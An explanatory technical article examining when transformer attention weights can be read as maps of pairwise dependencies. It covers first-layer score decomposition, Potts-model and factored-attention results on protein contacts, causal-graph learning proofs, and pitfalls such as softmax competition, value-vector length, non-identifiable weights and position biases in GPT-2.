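# Reading attention as a map of dependencies: why it can work in the first layer of a transformer and gets harder with depth

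## What is an attention matrix, and what would it mean to read it as a map of dependencies?

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of positions, each holding a vector, and passes information between positions by an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Nearly all large language models now use it, as do many models of proteins, genes and tabular data.

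An attention matrix is a table of numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that position j has in the mixture that position i receives. For ten words of input, the table has a hundred numbers, and it looks very much like a map of which words depend on which. Researchers in linguistics, biology and machine learning often use it as one. Whether they are right to do so depends on what they mean by a dependency and on which layer the matrix comes from.

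### One attention head, step by step

The input consists of features, such as words, amino acids, genes or columns of a table. The model first looks up an embedding for each feature, a vector of d numbers learned in training (d was 512 in the original transformer). Most transformers then add a second vector that encodes the feature's place in the sequence, because attention by itself ignores order. We write x_i for the sum at position i.

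A head computes one attention matrix. It multiplies each x_i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. For every pair of positions i and j, it computes the attention score s_ij by taking the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of components in each query and key vector (64 in the original transformer). The division is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. They suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

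That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to 1. It exponentiates every score and divides by the total for the row. Suppose position 1 has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of K, the whole table is

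A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k).

The head then multiplies A by the matrix of values V. In the example, position 1 receives 0.67 v_1 + 0.24 v_2 + 0.09 v_3. Models that generate text also set the score for every later position to minus infinity, so each position receives values only from itself and earlier positions, and every entry of A above the diagonal is zero.

### What the rest of a layer adds

A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. In the original translation model, the encoder, which is the half that processes the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 attention matrices for each sentence. "The" attention matrix of a transformer therefore means either one of these matrices or an average over them.

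*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. It describes a head as moving information between positions. The matrix A determines where the information comes from, while the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it determine what is moved. A weight of 0.67 therefore indicates the source of the information but not its content.

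Three more components complete the layer. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, so each position keeps part of what it held. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position. The original design applies it after the residual addition, an order that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN; other variants normalise at the start of each block. A feed-forward network, made of two linear maps with a simple nonlinearity between them, processes every position separately and in the same way. Attention is the only component that carries anything from one position to another, which is a large part of the matrix's appeal as a map.

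### The dependency reading in use

Reading attention as a map of dependencies means treating a large weight from position i to position j as evidence that input feature i depends on input feature j. The idea dates back to the original transformer paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit and thought that many of their heads behaved in ways related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. A textbook treatment, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), still lists "some interpretability" among the advantages of attention weights.

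In an example from tuberculosis research, Boutorh, Baghdadi and Daoud (2026), in *VAMP-Net*, trained a network to predict from a bacterium's mutations whether it resists a given drug. One branch is a transformer in which each position holds one genetic variant, such as a C replaced by a T at site 761155 of the genome. A second branch handles sequencing quality. The transformer has no positional encoding because the order in which a file lists mutations has no biological meaning.

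The authors believe the attention matrix "inherently encodes" the pairwise dependencies that the model has learned. To extract them, they took the weights of the first attention layer for each test sample, averaged them over the heads, combined the weight from i to j with the weight from j to i, and pooled the results over all test samples. They built a network from frequent variants with strong, recurring weights and used an algorithm to divide it into communities. They call the best-connected variants hubs and regard them as key drivers of the joint effect on resistance.

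The attention map for the drug rifampicin was dense and full of hubs, while the map for its close relative rifabutin was sparse, with a few strong links. Boutorh and colleagues conclude that resistance to rifampicin depends on many mutations acting together and resistance to rifabutin on only a few. But their rifampicin model had three attention layers, while their rifabutin model had one layer and embeddings twice as wide, so some of the contrast may be due to these differences.

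### Four things that "dependency" can mean

Statistical association is the weakest sense of dependency. According to *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, two variables are associated if observing one is informative about the other. Correlation is the usual measure of association.

Direct dependence asks for more: the two variables must remain associated once all the others are held fixed. A chain shows the difference. Let the activity of gene X drive that of gene Y, and let Y drive gene Z, with no other link between them. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and Y and Z also 0.8, then in a linear system X and Z have a correlation of 0.64, which anyone would call strong. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of Y, is

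r_XZ·Y = (r_XZ − r_XY r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XY²)(1 − r_YZ²)) = (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 0.

For X and Y, with Z held fixed, the same formula gives 0.62. Stein, Marks and Sander (2015), in *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models*, discuss a simulated chemical system with the same chain structure. Plain correlation produces a false link between the two ends of the chain, and partial correlation removes it. Partial correlation is certain to work for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, and it seems to do well on more realistic systems.

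Protein research ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Sites that touch in the folded molecule tend to mutate together, but if one site interacts with a second and the second with a third, the first and third will also covary, as *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* explains. Stein and colleagues show that, for the human protein RAS, a score based on direct couplings predicts the contacts far more accurately than one based on raw association. A map that cannot distinguish direct from indirect association will contain many links between pairs that covary but do not interact directly.

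The third sense, interaction, is a property of a function rather than of the data. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, define it as a non-additive effect: a function f has an interaction between x_1 and x_2 if it cannot be written as g(x_1) + h(x_2). The product term in w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2 is an interaction, and so is the effect of "not good" in a film review, where "not" reverses the meaning of "good". Similarly, three variables interact if f is not a sum of functions that each leave one of them out. The number of variables in an interaction is called its order.

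Interaction and association can occur without each other. Let f be 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 when they match. The tosses are independent, but they interact in f because whether changing one raises or lowers f depends on the other. Even strongly correlated variables do not interact in a function that only adds them.

This matters for the tuberculosis maps, because Boutorh and colleagues are looking for epistasis, an interaction in which one mutation changes another's effect on resistance. They validated their strongest pairs with Fisher's exact test, which measures whether two mutations turn up in the same bacteria more often than expected by chance. The rifampicin pair has an infinite odds ratio (at least one of the two mutations never occurred without the other) and a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸; the rifabutin pair has an odds ratio of 8.2 and a p-value of 0.007. But the test only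 shows association, so two mutations that a strain inherits together will pass it even if their effects on resistance simply add up. Boutorh and colleagues list genetic linkage and a shared resistance background among the possible explanations for the rifampicin pair, and they call their attention-based findings a "causality hypothesis" that needs laboratory work.

X causes Z if setting X to a value, as opposed to observing that value, is informative about Z. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes this as P(Z = z | do(X = x)). Pearl notes that causation, unlike association and conditional independence, can't be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, so every causal conclusion needs a causal assumption behind it. In the chain, X causes Z through Y, although X and Z have no direct dependence. If Y instead causes both X and Z, the three correlations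 and the partial correlations can stay exactly the same, but setting X no longer affects Z.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) interpret attention causally. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, they treat it as an estimate of a structural equation model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes. To find the causal links, they compute partial correlations between the vectors that represent the inputs in the deepest attention layer and give these to an established causal-discovery algorithm, rather than treating large attention weights as links. Pearl notes that methods of this kind rest on a causal assumption, called faithfulness, about how a system's structure shows up in its data.

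Kendiukhov (2026) used interventions as a harder test in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. Biologists had silenced one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed, and Kendiukhov tested whether attention weights from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in some 30 million cells, could pick out the genes that responded. AUROC measures the probability that a gene that responded scores higher than one that did not, and guessing gives 0.5. In a line of leukaemia cells, attention from layer 13 of 18 reached an AUROC of 0.704, and plain correlation reached 0.703.

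In retinal cells, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658. But in both cell types, the variance of a single gene's activity scored higher than either, at 0.88 and 0.87, because genes that fluctuate a lot tend to respond whichever gene is silenced. In the leukaemia cells, adding attention to a few single-gene statistics did not improve the prediction. The attention weights did carry a real signal about interventions, but that signal did not require a map of gene pairs.

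### Why the first layer is special

None of this settles which sense, if any, a given attention matrix supports. A more basic condition comes first: a weight between positions i and j has to concern input features i and j at all. In the first layer it does. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

s_ij = x_iᵀ W x_j, with W = W_QᵀW_K / √d_k.

Here x_i is the embedding e_i of one input feature plus a position vector p_i, so the score splits into four terms:

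s_ij = e_iᵀWe_j + e_iᵀWp_j + p_iᵀWe_j + p_iᵀWp_j.

A first-layer attention score depends only on two input features and their positions. In a model without positional encoding, such as the one for tuberculosis, only the first term remains. Normalising the vectors before attention preserves this property, because normalisation works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues use this to write the content part of the first-layer scores as a fixed table, which has one entry for every pair of words in the vocabulary and exists before the model processes any sentence. With about 50,000 vocabulary items, the table has 2.5 billion entries, which makes it harder to study than to define.

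Each weight depends on every score in its row, because the softmax divides by a total over the whole row. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, replacing the third input feature with one that scores 2 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, even though the first two features are the same. The ratio between the first two weights stays at 2.7, so the relative size of two first-layer weights in the same row depends only on the position that receives and the two positions it draws on.

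The score is also an interaction in the sense of Tsang and colleagues, because it is a sum of products between coordinates of x_i and coordinates of x_j. But this interaction is only in the score, and the values, the feed-forward network and any further layers come between the score and the model's output. Whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is a separate dispute.

From the second layer on, each vector that enters the formula combines the embedding of one input feature with information the first layer added from other positions. The score between positions i and j can therefore change when a third input feature changes, and a large weight no longer identifies the input features that produced it.

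## When does a single attention layer recover the true pairwise dependencies?

A first-layer attention matrix can be a correct map of pairwise dependencies because each score depends on only two input features and their positions. Whether the map is correct depends on what the layer has learned. The cleanest check is to generate data from known dependencies, train a small model on it and compare the model's weights with those dependencies. Several groups have done this, and some have proved that the weights must end up on the true links.

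### The Potts model

The Potts model is a probability distribution over sequences of discrete variables, one at each site, with a coupling between every pair of sites. It comes from the physics of magnets, so the variables are called spins and their possible values are called colours. For a protein, the sites are positions in the chain and the colours are the 20 amino acids. The direct couplings that Stein and colleagues used to predict contacts in RAS are parameters of such a model.

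Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, used a version with L sites and C colours. They write the colour at site j as a vector s_j, with a 1 in the entry for that colour and zeros elsewhere. The probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(−βH), where

H = −½ Σ_ij J_ij s_iᵀ U s_j.

J_ij is the strength of the coupling between sites i and j. The table U, which all pairs of sites share, scores how compatible each pair of colours is, and β sets how strongly the couplings shape the data. Suppose U has a large entry for a positive amino acid paired with a negative one. If J_ij is 1, sequences with opposite charges at i and j will be common. J maps only direct dependencies, so two sites with J_ij = 0 can still correlate strongly through a third site.

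Rende and colleagues trained networks on such sequences by masking: they hid one site and had the network predict its colour from the rest. The best possible prediction is the conditional distribution of the Potts model. Every term that does not involve site i cancels, which leaves

p(colour α at site i | all other sites) = exp(β Σ_j J_ij (U s_j)_α) / Σ_γ exp(β Σ_j J_ij (U s_j)_γ).

Multiplying s_j by U turns the colour at site j into a list of C scores, one for each colour that site i might have. The formula weights each list by J_ij, adds the lists and applies a softmax over the colours.

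### The same formula as an attention layer

Factored attention is a simplified form of attention in which the weights depend on positions only and the values depend on the input features only. In the version of Rende and colleagues, the output at the masked site is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij V s_j, with A_ij = exp((QᵀK)_ij) / Σ_k exp((QᵀK)_ik).

A softmax over colours then converts h_i into a prediction. The two formulas match piece by piece:

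| Potts conditional | Factored attention | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| s_j | s_j | gives the colour at site j |
| U | V | turns that colour into scores for the colours at site i |
| βJ_ij | A_ij | sets how much site j counts for site i |
| softmax over colours | softmax over colours | turns the total into probabilities |

Softmax weights cannot be negative, so one head can reproduce couplings only if they all have the same sign, and V has to set their overall scale. This was not a problem in the experiment, because every J_ij was 0 or 1.

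Rende and colleagues also show that the training loss is identical to that of the pseudo-likelihood method, which physicists and statisticians already used to estimate couplings. This method maximises the probability of each variable given the others. Its estimates converge to the true parameters as the number of samples grows, so the attention weights do too. This is guaranteed only when the data have exactly the form the layer can express.

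With 3,000 sequences of 20 sites and 20 colours, factored attention reached the lowest achievable test loss, and its matrix reproduced J. Results from smaller datasets can be misleading. In a simplified version that Rende and colleagues could solve exactly, the test loss rose as they added data, peaked when there were as many sequences as sites, then fell. In simulations with the actual Potts data, the loss also rose and then fell, but it peaked at a different number of sequences.

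### Why ordinary attention does worse on the same data

An ordinary one-layer transformer did not reach the optimal loss on these sequences, and its attention matrix only partly resembled J. A three-layer transformer predicted better, but Rende and colleagues found no straightforward way to combine its layers' attention matrices into one map.

The split of the first-layer score into four terms suggests why. The coupling between sites 3 and 8 is the same whichever amino acids sit there, so the score should contain only the position–position term, p_iᵀWp_j. In an ordinary layer, the weight from site 3 to site 8 also varies with the amino acid at site 8 and, through the softmax, with the amino acids everywhere else. The values should depend only on the amino acid, but they also carry the position vector. Training has to cancel these unwanted dependences, which was hard here because the same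 20 coordinates had to represent 20 colours and 20 positions.

Rende and colleagues tested the effect of the mixing by adding a parameter a that controls how much content enters the scores and how much position enters the values. The test loss was lowest at a = 0, where content and position are fully separate.

### Protein contacts

The true J is unknown for real proteins, but crystal structures show which sites touch. Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, introduced factored attention for this problem and tested it on 748 protein families. For each family they trained a model on an alignment, a table of related sequences in which each column corresponds to one site in the protein. They then excluded pairs of sites fewer than six positions apart, took the L strongest remaining predictions,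 where L is the length of the protein, and counted how many were true contacts.

The median share was 0.46 for factored attention and 0.47 for the Potts model. ProtBERT-BFD, a 30-layer transformer trained on a large protein database, scored 0.48. An ordinary single attention layer did worse at every alignment size. The first version of the work was titled *Single Layers of Attention Suffice to Predict Protein Contacts* (2020), which is true of factored attention but not of ordinary attention. In the median family, slightly more than half of the top L pairs were wrong, but the same was true of the Potts model, so simplifying attention explains little of the error.

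The good result required many heads because real pairs of sites interact in different ways, some through charge and others through size or shape, whereas all pairs in the artificial data shared one table U. Factored attention builds each pair's coupling table by multiplying each head's attention weight A_ij by that head's value table V and summing over heads. Bhattacharya and colleagues needed 256 heads to match the Potts model on the top L contacts, although 128 were enough for the top L/5. The value tables were largely universal. When they learned a set on one family, froze it, and trained only the queries and keys for the other 747, precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six families.

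The softmax also suits proteins because it tends to concentrate each site's attention weight on a few others. Across 15,051 structures, 80% of amino acids had four contacts or fewer, and 1.8% had more than ten.

Bhattacharya and colleagues, however, scored contacts by the overall size of each pair's full coupling table, including the values, rather than by the attention matrices alone. For the ordinary attention layer, they averaged the attention maps, so the comparison between the two varies both the model and the scoring method.

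Caredda and Pagnani (2025), in *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, help separate these two explanations. They trained factored attention on nine protein families and predicted contacts from the matrices A alone. They made each matrix symmetric, averaged over all heads, and applied a standard correction for sites that score high with everything. The accuracy was comparable to that of the full coupling tables, and each method did better on some families. Since factored attention loses so little accuracy when the values are ignored, the weak result for ordinary attention is probably due more to its input-dependent weights than to how Bhattacharya and colleagues read it.

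Caredda and Pagnani needed about 20 training runs to get a robust map. The loss has many local optima, and different random starts gave somewhat different contacts, though a core set appeared consistently. They also found single heads very hard to interpret. The map that matched the protein structure was an average over heads and runs, which is much more processed than the matrix of one head in one trained model.

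They also report a limit that matters for text generators. They built a version of the model that predicts each amino acid from only the earlier ones, and warn that its couplings no longer have the usual interpretation as direct ones. In the gene chain, X drives Y and Y drives Z. If the sequence lists the genes in the order X, Z, Y, the model must predict Z before it has seen Y. It then has only X as information, so a good model will link Z to X although they have no direct dependence.

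### Input-independent weights in quantum physics

In *Are queries and keys always relevant?* (2024), Rende and Viteritti examined whether attention weights need to depend on the input. They used transformers to approximate the ground state, or lowest-energy state, of a lattice of quantum spins. The network receives an arrangement of up and down spins, divided into two-by-two blocks, and returns a number used to estimate the state's energy. No state has less energy than the true ground state, so a lower energy means a better approximation.

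On a 10 by 10 lattice of spins, four-layer models with input-independent weights reached an energy of −0.497184. Two kinds of attention with queries and keys reached −0.497025 and −0.497108. The models with input-independent weights had fewer parameters and trained in 12.5 hours, compared with 28 hours for the others.

Rende and Viteritti then inspected one-layer models with queries and keys. Before training, the attention maps differed from one spin arrangement to another. After training, they were practically the same for every arrangement, so ordinary attention had learned the factored solution.

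Rende and Viteritti's explanation is that distant parts of a large physical system are nearly uncorrelated, so the attention weight between two distant blocks should be close to zero whatever their spins are. A score computed from the spins generally varies with them, so the way to keep the weight fixed is to shrink the queries and keys to zero. They expect the same in other fields where the relevant correlations are much shorter than the input, but caution that this may not hold for language, because correlations in literary texts can extend over arbitrarily long distances.

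This is good evidence that weights can settle into a fixed map, but weaker evidence that the map is correct, because there was no list of correct links for the main lattice model to compare it with. In a second model, whose ground state physicists know exactly, the spins form pairs. Rende and Viteritti constructed by hand a two-head factored layer that represents this state exactly, with one head for pairs inside a block and one for pairs that span two blocks. This shows that attention weights can represent the correct links, but they did not test whether training would find this solution.

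### How training finds a hidden causal graph

The Potts result shows where training ends up if it finds the best fit. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) analyzed the training process and proved that it leads to the correct dependencies.

The task has a hidden graph over positions, the same for every sequence, in which each position has at most one parent and the parent always comes earlier. A table of transition probabilities determines how a parent's symbol influences its child's, and a new table is drawn for each sequence. The last symbol of the sequence is random, and the model must predict what would follow it under the current table. The model therefore has to learn the graph during training and estimate the table from the current sequence.

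A two-layer model can solve the task by having every position in the first layer attend to its parent and copy the parent's symbol. In the second layer, the last position attends to positions whose parent's symbol matches the last symbol, and averages the symbols at those positions. For example, if the last symbol is A, there may be four positions whose parent holds A. If three of them hold B and one holds C, the model predicts B with probability 0.75. The hidden graph appears only in the first layer's attention matrix. A large weight in the second layer means that the attended position's parent has the same symbol as the last position.

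Why should gradient descent put the first-layer weights on the parents? Nichani and colleagues show that early in training the push on the score from position i to position j depends on how informative the symbols at i and j are about each other. They measure this by the χ² mutual information,

I(Y; Z) = Σ (p(y,z) − p(y)p(z))² / (p(y)p(z)),

which is zero if Y and Z are independent and equals the squared correlation if both have only two values. For the parent, the push is exactly this quantity. For any other earlier position, it is at most the average of two quantities: the information that i shares with its parent and the information that i shares with j.

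By the data processing inequality, if W influences Z only through Y, then W cannot be more informative about Z than Y is. Any information an earlier position shares with position i has to pass through the parent of i, so the parent is the most informative earlier position and gets the strongest push.

In a chain built from two symbols, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the push towards the parent is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The grandparent has a correlation of 0.64 with position i, and the push towards it is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. The gap is modest at first, but the parent's score keeps growing faster, and the softmax eventually gives the parent nearly all of the weight. By the end of training, the weight on the parent falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/T, where T is the sequence length. The grandparent gets almost no weight despite its strong correlation, so attention that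 was first driven by association ends up marking direct dependence.

The inequality can do this only because each position has a single parent. The direction of the links also comes from the order of the sequence rather than from the data. A position can attend only to earlier ones, so its children are never candidate parents, even though a child can be as informative about it as its parent. In Pearl's terms, the order is the causal assumption that the conclusion about direction requires.

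When a position has no parent, no earlier position is informative about it, so the attention weights in its row stay uniform. These weights can be large without indicating a dependency. For example, if position 2 has no parent, it puts a weight of one half on position 1.

For the proof, Nichani and colleagues fixed most of the model's weights at zero and trained the first layer before the second. They also assumed long sequences and rules that are neither nearly deterministic nor nearly random. The same pattern emerged when they trained all the weights of a less restricted model, in which symbols and positions occupy separate coordinates. With two or three parents per position, the first layer needed as many heads as each position had parents, and in the experiments each head learned one parent for every position, though they have no proof for this case.

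### When the weights depend on content

In the factored and causal-graph models, the links belong to positions. In many datasets they belong to the features themselves: a certain mutation affects another wherever the two appear in the list. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, study this case. They let S be the set of possible features and assume that the target at position i has the form

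y_i = Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) w(x_j).

Here f(α, β) is how strongly feature β affects feature α, and w(β) is the form β's influence takes. The model is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. The score x_iᵀCx_j then corresponds to f, and the value corresponds to w.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu prove that an embedding dimension of d = |S| is enough to represent every function of this form exactly, and that no smaller d is enough for all of them. With d = |S|, each feature can have its own coordinate, and C becomes a lookup table with one entry for every pair. With a smaller d, the table of scores has rank at most d, so its entries can't all be chosen freely. They expect this to cause only a small approximation error. In practice, d is much smaller than |S|. Their own language-model test used 768 dimensions for 50,257 vocabulary items.

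Learning the right function also requires sufficiently varied data. Each feature μ has a count table, with a row for each training sequence that contains μ and a column for how often each feature occurs in it. Every such table must have full column rank, which means that no feature's count is a fixed linear combination of the others. If mutation A never occurs without mutation B, and each occurs at most once per sequence, then both counts are always 1 in the sequences that contain A. The data then determine only the sum of A's effect on itself and B's effect on A, so many different tables f fit equally well. The strongest rifampicin pair of Boutorh and colleagues has this problem, since at least one of its two mutations never occurred without the other.

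If the data are varied enough and free of noise, an idealised form of gradient descent reduces the training error to zero, and the fitted model is also correct on new sequences, including longer and shorter ones. *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (2025) studies a similar one-layer model with noisy outputs and finds that learning the pairwise function avoids the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as vectors get longer.

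Yet a model can produce accurate outputs with parameters that don't match the expected solution. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained linear attention on a simulation of 20 agents moving on a grid, where each agent loses a point for every other agent it collides with. They had worked out by hand parameters that solve the problem. The trained model's error was about 10⁻⁷, but its parameters differed from theirs and were hard to interpret, especially when the embeddings were sine and cosine waves.

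The formula for y_i partly explains this, because the output depends only on the product of f and w. Doubling w(β) and halving f(α, β) for every α leaves every output unchanged but halves every attention score towards β. So in linear attention, a score measures dependency only when combined with the value. After Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied a transformation that combines the two, the learned and hand-made parameters agreed, with a mean squared difference of about 10⁻⁴.

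### The conditions behind the positive results

The Potts and linear-attention guarantees require pairwise dependencies. For example, if the third of three coin tosses is heads exactly when the first two differ, any two of the tosses are independent. The best-fitting Potts model therefore has no couplings, and factored attention would find no dependencies, even though any two tosses determine the third. Rende and colleagues expect learning such higher-order interactions to require additional layers.

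Language seems to contain much structure that pairs do not capture. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared one-layer language models with ordinary attention and with a version whose scores involve three positions at a time. With the same number of parameters, the three-way version lowered perplexity, roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word, from 62.3 to 51.3. It also used much more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

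All the proofs also concern a layer that reads the raw inputs. Even in the two-layer model of Nichani and colleagues, the first layer encodes the graph.

Every proof simplifies attention. Rende and colleagues separate content from position, Nichani and colleagues fix most of the weights at zero, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu remove the softmax. Ordinary attention has no such guarantee, and experiments with it have given mixed results. In the one-layer quantum models, training alone removed attention's dependence on the input. On the Potts data, training did not reach a position-only solution, although one would have predicted better.

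## What can mislead the reader of first-layer attention?

People usually read attention maps from ordinary models. Even in the first layer of these models, an attention weight can be large where there is no dependency, or small where there is one. Softmax, value vectors, multiple heads and position information can each cause this.

### A weight can rise because a competitor fell

In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first input feature changes so that its score drops from 2 to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second weight more than doubles, although its score is still 1 and the two features it connects have not changed. Anyone comparing the two maps would think that this link had grown stronger.

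Attention weights also depend on the number of positions. Each row sums to 1, so the average weight is 0.2 in a row of five positions and 0.02 in a row of fifty. When someone pools maps over samples of different lengths, such as lists of mutations from different bacteria, pairs that occur mostly in short lists will tend to rank highest.

Reading the scores instead of the weights removes the competition, but scores are not directly comparable across rows. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so a score of 3 in one row may mean no more than a score of 1 in another. It is safest to read the difference between two scores in the same row, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their weights.

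### A large weight can move very little

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

Σ_j A_ij f(x_j),

where f(x_j) is the value vector at position j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The contribution of position j is therefore a vector whose length is the weight times the length of f(x_j). A weight of 0.67 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.34, while a weight of 0.24 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.96.

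They measured these lengths in BERT, a 12-layer language model trained to fill in hidden words. On Wikipedia text, the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In one second-layer head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The effect was largest for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Many heads give it a lot of weight, but its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that weighted it most tended to take the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. The softmax forces a head to place its weight somewhere, and when the vector there is short, that weight adds little to the head's output.

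Kobayashi and colleagues tested weight times length on a translation model, using German sentences and English translations in which people had marked the corresponding words. When they matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, the alignment error rate in the best layer was 29.8%. Using weight times length instead reduced it to 25.0%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the best layer reduced errors far more than the correction did.

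The correction takes little compute in a first layer, because f(x_j) depends only on one input feature and its position. But a vector's length doesn't show its direction, and two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel when the head adds them.

### Different weights can give the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output generally does not determine its attention weights when the input is long.

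Stack the vectors f(x_j) as the rows of a matrix T, so that the head's output is AT. Now take one row a of the attention matrix and look for a change ã that leaves the output as it was. The change has to meet three conditions:

1. It must satisfy ãT = 0. Every row of T comes from a value vector with d_v components, so T has rank d_v at most. If the number of positions n is larger than d_v, the possible changes form a space of at least n − d_v dimensions, called the left null space of T.
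2. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of ã must sum to 0. This is one more linear equation, and it leaves at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions.
3. No new weight may be negative. Softmax weights are all greater than zero, so shrinking ã far enough always meets this condition.

BERT's heads have d_v = 64, so with an input of 128 positions, each row of attention weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output.

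Attention weights can change a lot without changing the output. For example, if three positions have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The middle position has most of the weight in the first case and almost none in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same output. The weights can change much less when one position already has nearly all the weight, because the others have almost none to lose.

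For inputs no longer than d_v, the attention weights are unique if the rows of T are linearly independent. For example, a table with 40 columns can have unique weights when the heads use 64-component values. But if two positions have the same value vector, only their total weight affects the output, so the split between them is arbitrary. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that words that occur together tend to have similar vectors, so the rows of T are more likely to become dependent as a text gets longer.

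Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. The head must be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. Each query and key has d_k components, so the table of scores has rank at most d_k. The researchers took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used the method of Brunner and colleagues to build 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. All of these needed a score table of rank higher than 64, the head's limit. This makes the weights look less arbitrary than the original result suggested, but the head might still be able to produce some alternative, since the researchers drew the matrices at random.

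Smaller queries and keys should make the attention weights closer to unique, and they did not lower accuracy on these simple tasks. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from 0.803 to 0.888 when queries and keys had 2 components instead of 64.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention matrix A that has no effect on the output. They split A into a component inside the left null space of T and a component perpendicular to it, and called the second one effective attention, which gives the same output as A. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as inputs grew longer. Effective attention also lacked the peak on the separator that the raw weights showed in the middle layers.

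In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks. In the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, the share of maps dominated by vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to markers, fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. The share with blocks of attention within a sentence rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. The separator and punctuation generally lost weight. The marker at the start of the input did not, although Brunner and colleagues had seen it lose weight in an example. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that this marker contributes little, so the two corrections can give different results for the same token.

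Effective attention can hide which positions a head selected, which makes it less useful for finding dependencies. In the three-position case, both sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers are proportional to the values 1, 2 and 3, and do not depend on which position the queries and keys favoured. They also don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. Effective attention describes what can influence the output, so the raw scores are a better place to look for what the head selected.

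### Position, rarity and duplicate heads in GPT-2

Position preferences are easiest to see in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) breaks the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into components without running the model on any text.

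GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector to every query. This adds two terms to the usual four in a first-layer score, one depending only on the token at j and the other only on the position j. Layer normalisation divides all six by a measure of the spread of the vectors involved, so the terms are not completely separate.

Two of the terms depend only on position. One rises almost steadily with j, and the other oscillates. Together they favour the nearest earlier tokens, whatever those tokens are. Kamoda and colleagues compared the weights these two terms predict for position 500 with the average weights on real web text. The two sets of weights agreed well in head 7 but not in head 1, because the token–token term dominates there. A large weight on a nearby token in head 7 may therefore reflect only how close that token is.

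The term that depends only on the token at j creates another false signal. In head 7, this term has a rank correlation of −0.68 with how common the token is, so rare tokens attract weight from every later position. On an attention map, a rare token therefore looks as if many later tokens depend on it. The first position also attracts weight for reasons unrelated to its content, an effect called an attention sink.

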